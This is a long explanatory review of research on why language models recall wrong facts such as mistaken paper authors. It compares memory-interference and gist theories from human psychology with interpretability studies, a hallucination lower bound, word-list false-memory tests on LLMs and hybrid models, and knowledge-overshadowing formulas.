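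As a side effect of the correction, the title of Kaplan's own paper returns Kaplan with a strength of 0.89 instead of 1 after the first exposure, and Tay with 0.18. Such damage is one reason McClelland argues that a network should learn slowly, with old and new examples mixed together, and that the brain needs another place for arbitrary one-off facts. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that memories first form through changes in the hippocampal system, a region deep in the brain, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns gradually.

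Facts can share weights without mixing. If no title's list of numbers can be built by scaling and adding the lists of other titles, enough error correction removes the interference completely, even for titles that overlap heavily. But a network whose lists have 1,000 entries can have at most 1,000 such titles. Beyond that, it generally cannot recall every arbitrary fact exactly. Language models are far larger and more complicated, so this exact limit does not apply to them. Still, the calculation suggests that facts should mix when a model has too little training on a fact or too many facts for the available space.

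### Mixing at the moment of recall

If people combine memories whenever they recall something, everyday memory should be full of blends. Nystrom and McClelland (1991), in *Blend Errors During Cued Recall*, tested this with sentences such as "The doctor gave the plumber the coat in the lobby". Another sentence in the list kept the doctor and the plumber but replaced the coat with a watch and the lobby with a kitchen. Participants rated how plausible each sentence was, without knowing that a memory test would follow. Five minutes later, they saw the sentence with two words missing and had to fill in both from the same original. An answer that mixed words from the two originals, such as "coat" and "kitchen", counted as a blend.

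In the first experiment, 35 people blended overlapping sentences in 5.4% of their first attempts and unrelated sentences in 0.7%. A later paper, *Trace synthesis in cued recall* (Nystrom and McClelland, 1992), reports four experiments in which blends occurred on about 5% of opportunities. Reinitz and colleagues had already shown that people sometimes join parts of unrelated items. These results show that blending is several times more likely when the items overlap, although it is still uncommon.

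In another of the 1991 experiments, the paired sentences shared only two words, so the cue fully matched only one of them. Blends made up 4.0% of the answers. A more common error, which looking only for blends would miss, was to give both missing words from the other sentence (9% of answers). In a language model, the equivalent error would be substituting a whole record.

Nystrom and McClelland then tried to reproduce the results with a computer model, which at first seemed likely to blend sentences far too often. The model matched the results after two changes. They added random noise, which helped the network settle on one complete sentence instead of a mixture of two, and they gave each link between a sentence and one of its words a 20% chance of being absent. They concluded that blends mostly occur when part of a memory is missing and a similar memory fills the gap, and that complete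 memories seldom merge. This supports the gist hypothesis's prediction that substitution happens where the exact detail is weak.

The experiment does not show that shared weights cause blends. The computer model had a separate unit for every sentence, so its memories mixed only during recall. Nystrom and McClelland also accept that a person might retrieve one sentence, find a word missing, then search again and retrieve the other. They leave open whether networks with fully superimposed memories could produce so few blends. A language model's blended answer could likewise come from interference in the weights or from a poor choice among facts that the weights hold separately.

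### Gist-like distortion in generative networks

More recent models of human memory use networks that generate their output, which brings them closer to language models. In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) modeled the hippocampus as a network that memorizes an event after a single exposure. Random noise makes this network replay stored events, and the replays train a second network, which represents the neocortex. The second network compresses each event into a short list of underlying features and rebuilds the event from that list.

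They tested the basic design on 10,000 simple computer-generated scenes. After training, the second network could reconstruct a whole scene from part of one. Because it rebuilds each event from regularities across many events, its memories become more abstract and more useful for new situations, but also more prone to gist-based distortion. In an extended version, the first network keeps exact copies only of the details that the second predicts badly, and these replace the corresponding parts of the prediction during recall. The reconstruction resembles gist memory in fuzzy-trace theory, and the stored details resemble verbatim memory.

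In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) replaced the second network with a language model, Mistral 7B. The simulated hippocampus stores a compressed version of each episode along with its most surprising parts, and the language model expands them into a full account. Further training uses these accounts instead of the originals, so any distortion in them can carry over into the weights. Retraining the model on its own reconstruction of a story increased the distortion.

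A language model working without search has only one of the two parts, the generative network. It can still store more than gist, because Spens and Burgess point out that language models can memorize specific sequences as well as general patterns. But when its exact memory of a detail is weak, it has no second store to correct the reconstruction. Their simulations also concern a drift toward what is typical, which is of little help in predicting which author a model will name, because names like Kaplan and Tay can't be averaged the way two scenes can.

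### Adding up evidence inside a language model

The simple network above returns a sum of contributions from different facts. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that language models also recall facts by addition, though they add different things. They studied the open model Pythia-2.8b as it completed prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, which is roughly the sum of contributions from the model's components. The researchers could therefore measure how much each component raised or lowered each word's score. They also split the contributions of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one, by source word.

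Some heads drew on the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads drew on "is in the country of" and raised the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads did both. The MLP layers, the model's other main components, also raised the scores of many countries without favoring the correct one. Most of these contributions could not have produced the right answer alone, but together they gave "Italy" the highest score because it was both a country and connected with the Colosseum.

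Chughtai and colleagues explain the principle with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It can add one point if the number is even, add another if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 score above zero. This works as long as the points are balanced. If even numbers got two points instead of one, the network would also accept 4, because a strong partial match can score above zero on its own.

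The heads also contribute when their information is irrelevant. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the score of "basketball". This normally does no harm, because the relation raises the scores of countries, not sports. But when the question asks for a researcher's name, the relation would raise researchers in general, and the title would raise whatever the training text connects with scaling laws. Both would raise Kaplan's score, even if nothing in the weights connects him with Tay's paper.

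This would explain why wrong values tend to be of the right type. It may also help explain why only 16% of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' study depended heavily on the subject. If a model has learned little about a subject, its choice among names of the right type depends almost entirely on the relation's contribution, and the error would look more like a guess than a mix-up with a neighbor. The two studies used different models and methods, so this is only a possible connection.

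Chughtai and colleagues did not study mistakes. They used a small, handwritten dataset and kept only the facts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. They found similar mechanisms in several other models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, which would make the contributions less independent.

The mechanism they found also works in only one direction. Learning to produce B after reading A strengthens nothing that leads from B to A. They offer this as a partial explanation for the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A". Direction therefore matters in language models, as it does for word associations in people, but co-occurrence counts don't record it.

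### From scores to a wrong name

A function called softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total:

probability of a name = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all names.

Suppose the question about Tay's paper has three possible answers, and evidence from neighboring facts gives Kaplan 3 points, Tay 1 and a third researcher 0. These scores are invented.

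| Exact memory for Tay | Kaplan | Tay | Third researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 1 point | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 2 points | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 4 points | 12% | 88% | 1% |

A lead of two points gives Kaplan more than seven times Tay's probability. If exact memory adds one point for Tay, Tay's probability more than doubles, but a model that always picks the likeliest name will still answer "Kaplan". If exact memory adds four points, Tay becomes the clear favorite. The neighbor evidence then has little effect, but Kaplan would still appear in about one answer in eight if the model chose names at random according to their probabilities.

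The top row also illustrates a problem with measuring weak memory. Kim and colleagues counted a fact as accessible if a model got it right in any of 30 rephrasings. A model that gave Tay an 11% chance each time, independently, would name him at least once in 30 attempts about 97% of the time. It could pass the test with no exact memory of the paper, because Tay is also a plausible name for a paper on scaling. A fairer test would compare how often the model names Tay for this paper and for similar papers by other people.

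Softmax also discards the source of each point, so it is impossible to tell from the probabilities whether Kaplan's three points came from similarity, fame or the citation in the abstract. Finding out requires changing the training data or tracing the contributions inside the model.

### Why the model answers at all

In the example, the three names share all the probability, but a real model can also output "I don't know." Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced part of the mechanism behind this response in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found features that promote a "can't answer" response by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that switch it off. When they artificially activated the familiarity features for a made-up person, the model invented answers about him.

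The circuit can fail when the model knows a name well but not the detail in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Recognizing Karpathy's name apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he wrote.

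This explains why the model gave an answer but not why the answer was that title. Karpathy co-authored a different paper with "ImageNet" in its title, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, so the error looks like a substitution from a close neighbor. That paper is also one of the best known in the field, so its fame could explain the error too. The circuit helps predict when the model will err, since questions that pair a famous name with an obscure detail should be risky, but it doesn't help predict which wrong answer the model will give. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

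A model can make such errors even when it has the correct details. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time when they saw only the candidates' names. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

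Hu and colleagues also present a theorem under which the more frequent of two associations prevails. It mainly assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because a model that does not use the description can choose between them only by frequency.

They argue that the assumption can fail when two candidates often appear together in the training text, because the model may have learned to tell them apart and may then avoid the error. Under the gist hypothesis, co-occurrence is usually a source of confusion. Kaplan's name appears in the abstract of Tay's paper, so the model should confuse the two if the gist hypothesis is right, but it may instead have learned to separate them. Much may depend on whether the text contrasts the two or only mentions both.

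### What rare facts make unavoidable

Better training could in principle fix all these mechanisms, but Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some errors would remain. Their theorem is a precursor to Kalai and colleagues' result on birthdays, and it also concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday.

The theorem applies to calibrated models. In their sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes models in this direction because it rewards accurate prediction. Under the assumptions below, with at least 99% probability,

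error rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n.

Here n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, and C is the model's calibration error. With invented values of one million documents, 200,000 facts that appear once, a calibration error of 0.02 and a million falsehoods for every truth, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%.

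The argument starts with an estimate I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of facts that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If a fifth of the facts in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the facts in further text of the same kind will be ones that were not in the training text. To be calibrated, the model has to give roughly that much probability to statements outside its training data. Nearly all such statements are false, and nothing in the data marks the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

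The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A looser version allows some of these statements to be up to r times as likely as average, which multiplies the third term by r and weakens the bound.

The equal-likelihood assumption fits authorship poorly, because a researcher who has written five papers on scaling is more likely than a marine biologist to have written another. Like the later result, the theorem bounds only the total rate of false statements, so it neither supports nor contradicts the gist hypothesis.

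Post-training can take a model below the limit by making it less calibrated, for instance by teaching it to decline to answer.

### Can interference explain bad references?

Kalai and Vempala state that their theorem does not account for made-up references. A publication is usually listed in several places, such as its authors' CVs, university pages and scholarly indexes, so few references except the newest appear only once. Kalai and Vempala also describe an artificial calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than M, which proves that their bound is close to the best possible. If every reference appeared at least twice, that model would make no errors about references. Real models do make such errors, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible reason, since the weights must store much besides article titles.

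The theorem may apply to more of a reference than this suggests, because each reference contains several facts. A paper with ten authors may appear in hundreds of documents as "Tay et al.", while very few list its seventh author. Its title can therefore appear often even if its full author list appears only about once. Counting appearances separately for each field would show how much of the gap this accounts for.

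Interference is a plausible explanation for much of the rest, and it is compatible with limited capacity. In the simple network, some interference can't be trained away because the network has run out of room. Capacity would then determine how many facts the model gets wrong, and interference would determine which wrong values it gives instead. Interference from a similar fact that appeared many more times would also explain how a model can miss a fact it has seen many times.

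That explanation is proved only for the simple network, where we can calculate which neighbor will intrude. In language models, Chughtai and colleagues measured how separate contributions add up, but in correct answers about well-known subjects. Hu and colleagues measured confusion between similar people, but they supplied the candidates. Applying these results to a wrong author on a real paper is still an analogy, as is the comparison with people who put a coat in the wrong room.

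Smith and colleagues found that reference quality rose with the number of works on a topic. This also appears to conflict with interference between similar facts, which should make references worse on crowded topics than on sparse ones. However, their models could choose which papers to cite, and a large topic offers more famous papers to choose from. Papers in a large topic probably also appear more often in the training text, so the benefit of repetition could hide the harm from crowding.

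A cleaner test would hold constant the total number of facts and how often the target fact appears, and vary only how often a similar fact appears. The error rate for the target should stay about the same if capacity alone causes the errors. If interference causes them, errors should increase as the similar fact becomes more common, and the additional wrong answers should come from the similar fact.

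## Word-list memory tests given to language models

Several groups have given language models the word lists that psychologists give to people. Depending on the study, models accept none of the lures, about a tenth of them or nearly all of them. The difference mostly depends on whether the model can still look up the list when it answers.

### Lists the model can still read

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest version of the test in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They put twelve word lists in the first message of a conversation, then asked 168 times whether a given word had been on any of them. They tested six open models, with 30 variations in the wording and layout of the prompt. People tested on these lists accept about 70% of the lures.

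| Model | Lures accepted | Other unseen words accepted | Studied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The larger models were almost unaffected by the lures. Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted other unseen words just as often, which suggests a general tendency to answer yes. Only Gemma 2 9B and, to a lesser extent, Llama 3.1 8B made the error the lists are designed to produce, which is to accept lures more readily than other unseen words.

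De Langis and colleagues suggest that models encode the lists more reliably than human short-term memory does. This is unsurprising because most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare the current word with a stored record of every earlier word in the prompt. The exact list therefore stays available throughout the test, as if a person were taking it with the list on the table. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, recollection rejection should nearly always succeed.

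*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports a small lure effect in GPT-4.1. The model read 120 words from eight lists and then judged whether it had read each of 48 words, half of which it had. It accepted every studied word, 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. The difference is in the expected direction, but each test had only eight lures from lists the model had read, so 11.4% is about one lure per test. Two smaller open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure, so small models are not always more susceptible than large ones.

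In one condition, GPT-4.1 had to solve arithmetic problems between reading the words and taking the test. Such a delay would weaken a person's verbatim traces, but the list was still in the model's prompt, and the model recognized every studied word.

### Recombined facts in a long prompt

Another experiment in the same study tested the fan effect and produced far more errors, which were also much closer to blends. An item's fan is the number of studied facts it appears in. People are slower and often less accurate when they judge facts about items with a high fan.

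GPT-4.1 read 980 facts that each placed a made-up object in a made-up location. Each name appeared in 1 to 20 facts. The model then judged all 980 true pairs, mixed with 980 false ones that recombined studied objects and locations. The researchers did this five times with new names.

As the number of facts about a name (its fan) increased from 1 to 20, the model's acceptance of false pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, while its acceptance of true pairs barely changed, from 97.0% to 98.8%. False acceptances also rise with fan in people, from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4 in a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross.

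The pattern fits a family of theories called global matching, in which a person compares a test item with everything they studied and adds up the partial matches. Every fact that contains one part of a false pair adds to that pair's total, much as neighboring facts add interference in a simple network with shared weights. The result supports the prediction that errors increase with the number of similar facts. As with Reinitz and colleagues' nonsense words, though, the effect doesn't require gist.

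Some of the apparent fan effect may come from the test itself. False acceptances also rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280, as earlier questions accumulated in the prompt. Names with a high fan appeared in more of those earlier questions.

The published description of the false pairs is also hard to reconcile with the numbers. Twenty objects and twenty locations can form only 400 pairs, and the model studied all 400 at fan 20, which leaves no false pairs to test. At fan 12, only 160 unstudied pairs remain for 240 questions. The researchers must have built some false pairs differently than they describe. False acceptances had already begun to rise at fan 3, where there are enough unstudied pairs.

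Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found that training can affect judgments about a list in the prompt. They showed models half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a given member was on the list. When it was absent, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave the correct answer a lower probability if the member was typical of its category. The prompt didn't include information about typicality, so the difference had to come from the weights.

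This result is fragile. Four other models showed no significant effect, and the researchers chose their cut-offs for excluding low-probability answers after seeing the data. They also measured the probability of correct answers, not the number of mistakes, and they say it is unclear whether the effect leads to mistakes.

### Lures among embeddings

Some systems search text by meaning, without matching exact words. They represent each piece of text as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A vector database stores embeddings and finds the ones closest to a query. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

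Barman, Starenky and colleagues applied this method to 24 published word lists in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026). Their system accepted a word if its similarity to the studied words reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, it accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) and no unrelated words. They compare this with a human rate of about 55% and stress that they did not tune the system to match it.

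The researchers chose the threshold because it excluded all unrelated words. That rule is reasonable, but any higher threshold would also exclude them and might accept fewer lures. With only 24 lures, each one changes the acceptance rate by about four percentage points, which is more than the gap between the system and people.

Their follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the match depends on the setup. It reports the same 58.3% for the same embedding model, but at a threshold of 0.864. A second system, which used another embedding model and linked similar items in a graph, accepted only 5 of the 24 lures (20.8%).

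The more reliable finding is that, across a wide range of thresholds, the lures lie among the studied words and well apart from unrelated ones. Comparing the lists one by one would better test whether this explains human errors, since people falsely recall "window" far more often than "king". The embedding model was also built for sentences, so one built for single words might give different rates.

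*The Price of Meaning* includes a theorem about why such lures are hard to exclude. It assumes that the memory turns each item x into a list of numbers φ(x), gives it a score f(x) by taking a weighted sum of those numbers, and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold τ. It also assumes that the lure lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words. If every studied word beats the threshold by at least m, and the list of weights has length 1, then

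f(lure) ≥ τ + m − δ.

The score of an average is the average of the scores, so a lure exactly at the average would also exceed the threshold by at least m. Moving it a distance δ away can lower its score by at most δ. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, every studied word scores at least 0.90 and the lure is 0.04 from the average. The lure then scores at least 0.86, so the system accepts it. If δ is zero, no threshold lets the system accept all the studied words and reject the lure.

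Under the theorem, a system can avoid these errors only by setting its threshold so high that it rejects some studied words, or by keeping an exact record and checking it.

It also doesn't explain why the system accepted only 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). Barman and colleagues report that δ was smaller than m for all 24, so the system should have accepted every one. Either the margins they measured belong to a different threshold, or the system's scoring rule differs from the one in the theorem.

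They also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each list in the prompt, and it accepted none of the lures. They attribute this to explicit reasoning that overrides the similarity between the lure and the studied words. But they asked for a yes or no and scored the first one in the reply, so the model may have looked up the word in the list through attention instead of reasoning.

### Taking away the exact record

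If exact lookup hides a gist-like memory, removing the lookup should reveal it. An early comparison of two model designs suggested that it does. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) had models read a list of nouns, a short story and then a second list. They measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives the next word a low probability.

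Armeni and colleagues tested GPT-2, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, on repeated lists of nouns. When a list of ten unrelated nouns was repeated, GPT-2's surprisal fell to 2% of its level on the first reading, or to 58% if the order changed. The LSTM's surprisal fell by only about 5%, and only when the nouns shared a theme. This drop was about the same whether or not the order changed. The researchers describe what the LSTM kept as a semantic gist.

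Hybrid models combine both designs. Their attention store grows with the text and keeps a separate record for each word, while their recurrent state is a summary of fixed size that the model updates as it reads. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the two with a procedure they call split-prefill:

1. They write a single message that contains a context, such as a word list, followed by a question, and cut it immediately after the context.
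2. They run the model over the context once and save both the attention store and the recurrent state.
3. They start with an empty memory and restore both stores, only the attention store or only the recurrent state.
4. They give the model the question, which it processes normally with both mechanisms, and record the answer it produces when it always picks the likeliest next word.

The question is identical each time, so any difference between the answers depends on what the model has kept from the context.

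Much of the public software for hybrid models ignores a restored recurrent state, without any error message, when the question is fed in as one block, which would make the state seem to contain nothing. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked that restoring the state changed each model's output. In one model, the change was exactly zero until they fed in the question piece by piece.

Qwen3.5-4B used the two stores for different tasks. It looked up values in a small dictionary correctly 89% of the time with only the attention store and never with only the recurrent state. When the context specified which language to use, it used that language 1% of the time with only the attention store and 70% of the time with only the recurrent state.

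Two other papers also link lookup to attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in three hybrid models, and retrieval from the prompt fell to 0%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads. Removing any one of 11 attention heads seriously damaged lookup, but only 5 recurrent heads had the same effect when removed individually.

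For the word-list test, Afendulev and colleagues used lists of eight to ten words. The test word was a related lure, an unrelated word or a word from the list, with 100 examples of each. They ran the smaller models three times and the two largest once. With both stores restored, no model accepted any lures. The table shows how often the models answered yes with only the recurrent state restored.

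| Model | Related lures | Unrelated words | Words on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B was given a list of words related to sleep and accepted "sleep", a lure that was not on the list, almost as readily as a word it had read. It rarely accepted unrelated words, so it was not simply accepting every word. With only the attention store, it accepted no lures but missed 29% of the words on the list.

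This is the closest match to fuzzy-trace theory in any of these experiments. The model builds two records of the same text in parallel. One helps it accept anything that fits the theme, and the other lets it reject what was not in the text.

The match is less clear in some of the other models. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of the lures whether it had only the recurrent state or only the attention store, so its errors did not depend on losing the exact record. With only the attention store, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of the lures and 56% of the unrelated words, which looks more like a general breakdown than a false memory.

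### Halves of two words

Afendulev and colleagues also adapted the memory-conjunction test of Reinitz and colleagues. A list might include "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the model would be asked whether it included "sunlight". They wrote 200 such items, with control lists that contained only the first half of the test word, only the second half or neither.

With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of the recombined words when the list had contained both halves. It accepted 18% when the list had only the first half, 5% when it had only the second half and 10% when it had neither. The rate with both halves is higher than the two single-half rates added together, so it matters that both were in the list. The controls also count against another possible explanation, that the model accepts "sunlight" because it is close in meaning to "moonlight". If that were enough, lists with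 only the second half should have produced many more errors.

Qwen3.5-9B, Falcon-H1-3B and Falcon-H1-34B showed the same pattern at lower rates, accepting 15% to 17% of recombined words. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined words and 68% of unrelated ones, so the effect was small compared with its general tendency to accept words. Qwen3.5-27B showed no conjunction effect, since it accepted 52% of recombined words and about as many (50% and 52%) when only one half was present.

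The recurrent state was also poor at recognizing whole words in this test. Qwen3.5-4B accepted only 53% of the compounds on the list, compared with 98% of the listed words in the other test. The state seems to preserve a shared theme much better than it preserves which halves belong together.

Afendulev and colleagues warn that split-prefill creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, where a model's attention store and recurrent state always develop together. Emptying one may cause errors unrelated to the other's contents. To address this, they combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both came from normal reading. Qwen3.5-4B then always gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language specified in the second.

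That is good evidence for the division between lookup and language. However, they did not report a similar swap for the lures or the recombined words, so the warning still applies to the results that matter most for gist. Most models rarely accepted unrelated words, which makes a complete breakdown unlikely but does not rule out a partial one.

### From the prompt to the weights

All the word-list tests cover text in the prompt. When a model gives a wrong author or year, it is usually relying on parametric memory and has no copy of the training text to check. A model that rejects every lure in a prompt may therefore still mix up facts from its training.

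Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted none of the 24 lures, but it did worse on factual questions. Barman and colleagues gave it questions from the PopQA collection, with nothing to consult, and grouped them by how many similar sentences they found in a sample of Wikipedia. The model answered all the questions correctly when there were fewer than 50 similar sentences, 25.7% when there were 50 to 200, and 11.3% when there were more than 1,000.

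They interpret the decline as interference in the weights. The gist hypothesis also predicts a decline, but the Wikipedia sample is not Qwen's training text, and questions on crowded subjects may be harder for other reasons. The first group's perfect score and the steep fall after it also suggest that the group may be small or unusual. Accuracy alone does not show whether the wrong answers came from neighboring facts.

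The recurrent state differs from the weights, although both compress a lot of text into a fixed amount of space. It summarizes one passage after a single reading, while training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of passages and can repeatedly correct the same fact. Many of the models that researchers have tested for factual errors, including Llama 3, have no recurrent state.

Even in hybrid models, the division between the stores may not apply to facts learned in training. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that interventions on attention had the larger effect both in tasks that used knowledge from training and in those that used the prompt. Attention therefore does more than look up exact words, and the recurrent state is not simply where the gist of training is stored.

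Recognition tests, like multiple-choice questions, also give the model a candidate answer. A closer equivalent of the word-list experiment would put the related facts into the training text, leave them out of the prompt and see which wrong answer the model produces.

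## Models trained on data with known imbalances

Researchers who write their own training text know exactly which facts share wording and how often each one appears. Zhang and colleagues, who reported the Kaplan example, used this approach to study what they call knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

### A formula for the error rate

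Zhang and colleagues start with two sets of true statements, set A with m statements and set B with a smaller number, n. All the statements share some words, and each has a few others that distinguish it from the rest. The statements in set A all have one answer, and those in set B have a different one. In one of their illustrations, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". Overshadowing occurs when a model reads "Happy Groundhog" and answers "Year".

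They measure it with the relative hallucination rate,

R = HR ÷ RR,

where HR is how often the model gives set A's answer to a prompt from set B, and RR is how often it gives that answer to a prompt from set A, where it is correct. If a model says "Year" after 90% of the set A prompts and 45% of the set B prompts, R is 0.5.

Three variables are supposed to determine R:

- The popularity ratio is P = m ÷ n.
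- The length ratio is L = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) ÷ length of the distinguishing words.
- The model size, S, is the number of parameters.

When the researchers varied one of these and held the other two constant, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable:

R(P) = α log(P ÷ P_c), R(L) = β log(L ÷ L_c), R(S) = γ log(S ÷ S_c).

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Doubling P adds the same amount to R whether P goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100.

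For example, a model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, a politician. Only "singer" rules him out, and prompts about politicians share the other six words, so L = (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. If the prompt said "singer and songwriter", three words would distinguish it, so L would fall to (6 + 3) ÷ 3 = 3 and, according to the formula, R would fall by β log(7 ÷ 3). Zhang and colleagues explain the effect as the model answering as if the distinguishing words were missing.

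The main experiment used random strings of tokens (words and pieces of words) as statements. Popularity ratios ranged from 2:1 to 100:1, with 100 pairs of sets at each ratio. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters.

The paper describes the training inconsistently. The main text says the researchers trained every model from scratch on 19.6 million tokens, but a table gives 1.96 million, and an appendix describes fine-tuning (further training) Llama-2-7B, an already trained model. This matters most for the effect of size, because already trained models from different developers differ in much more than size.

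An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives figures that show how well a logarithm fits. When Llama-2-7B answered questions about where events took place, R was 51.2% at a ratio of 10:1, 59.4% at 25:1, 67.8% at 50:1 and 74.4% at 100:1. A straight line through the first and last points, in base-10 logarithms, is

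R = 51.2 + 23.2 log₁₀(P ÷ 10).

The line gives 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, within about one percentage point of the measured rates. The fit is worse for another model, GPT-J-6B, where the equivalent line overestimates both middle values by about 18%.

No such line can hold for every ratio. This one reaches 100% at about 1,270:1, and in natural text a famous fact can easily appear thousands of times as often as an obscure one.

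### Predicting errors on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues then used the formulas fitted to random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The tasks covered the times and places of events, people's genders, negation, inequalities, logical order and altered proverbs. Most of the facts were invented, so that the models could not already know them. The relative prediction error,

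|predicted rate − actual rate| ÷ actual rate,

averaged 8.0%. For an actual rate of 60%, that would be a miss of about five percentage points.

This is an impressive error forecast because it can be made before the model is trained. But the earlier paper's figures suggest that P and S are not enough to predict the rate. At a ratio of 10:1, the rate for Llama-2-7B was 78.5% on random tokens, 72.7% on negation, 57.8% on gender and 45.7% on the times of events. Differences in L or in the tasks must explain the spread.

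The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. They derive an upper limit on the model's error on set A, which includes the term

√(log(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2m),

where δ is the chance that the limit fails. The term shrinks as m grows, and another part of the limit shrinks as L grows. A model should therefore generalize better from popular statements when there are many of them and they share a lot of wording. However, the limit applies only to the popular statements. That better generalization on set A causes more errors on set B is an interpretation, although the experiments support it.

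### Known and unknown competitors

Zhang and colleagues choose the wrong answer, set A's, before they train the model, and R counts only that answer. The formulas therefore predict how often a known wrong answer will replace the correct one. They don't identify the likely wrong answer in a real body of text, or predict how errors would be divided among several wrong answers.

To apply the formulas to Tay's paper, someone would have to suggest Kaplan and then work out P and L. Even L is ambiguous, because it depends on which words count as shared. The full title has 11 words, and if only "Scaling Laws" counts, L is 11 ÷ 9, or about 1.2. If the eight words of the question that introduced the title also count, L is 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1. Both values are low, so if the formulas apply here, most of the effect would have to come from Kaplan's popularity.

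Zhang and colleagues say that precisely measuring the popularity of facts in natural text is still an open problem, but they did examine OLMo, a model whose training text is public. When they asked it who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. They counted only 1.6 affirmative statements for every negative one. They give a few such examples but no error rates, so the examples cannot test the formulas.

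The popular set also differs from a single famous paper mentioned many times. At 100:1, a hundred different statements built from random tokens share one answer, and one statement has a different answer. This pattern favors learning a rule, and overshadowing means the model applies that rule to the exception. The equivalent for authorship would be Kaplan writing a hundred papers with similar titles and Tay writing one. Repeated mentions of a single Kaplan paper might have a different effect.

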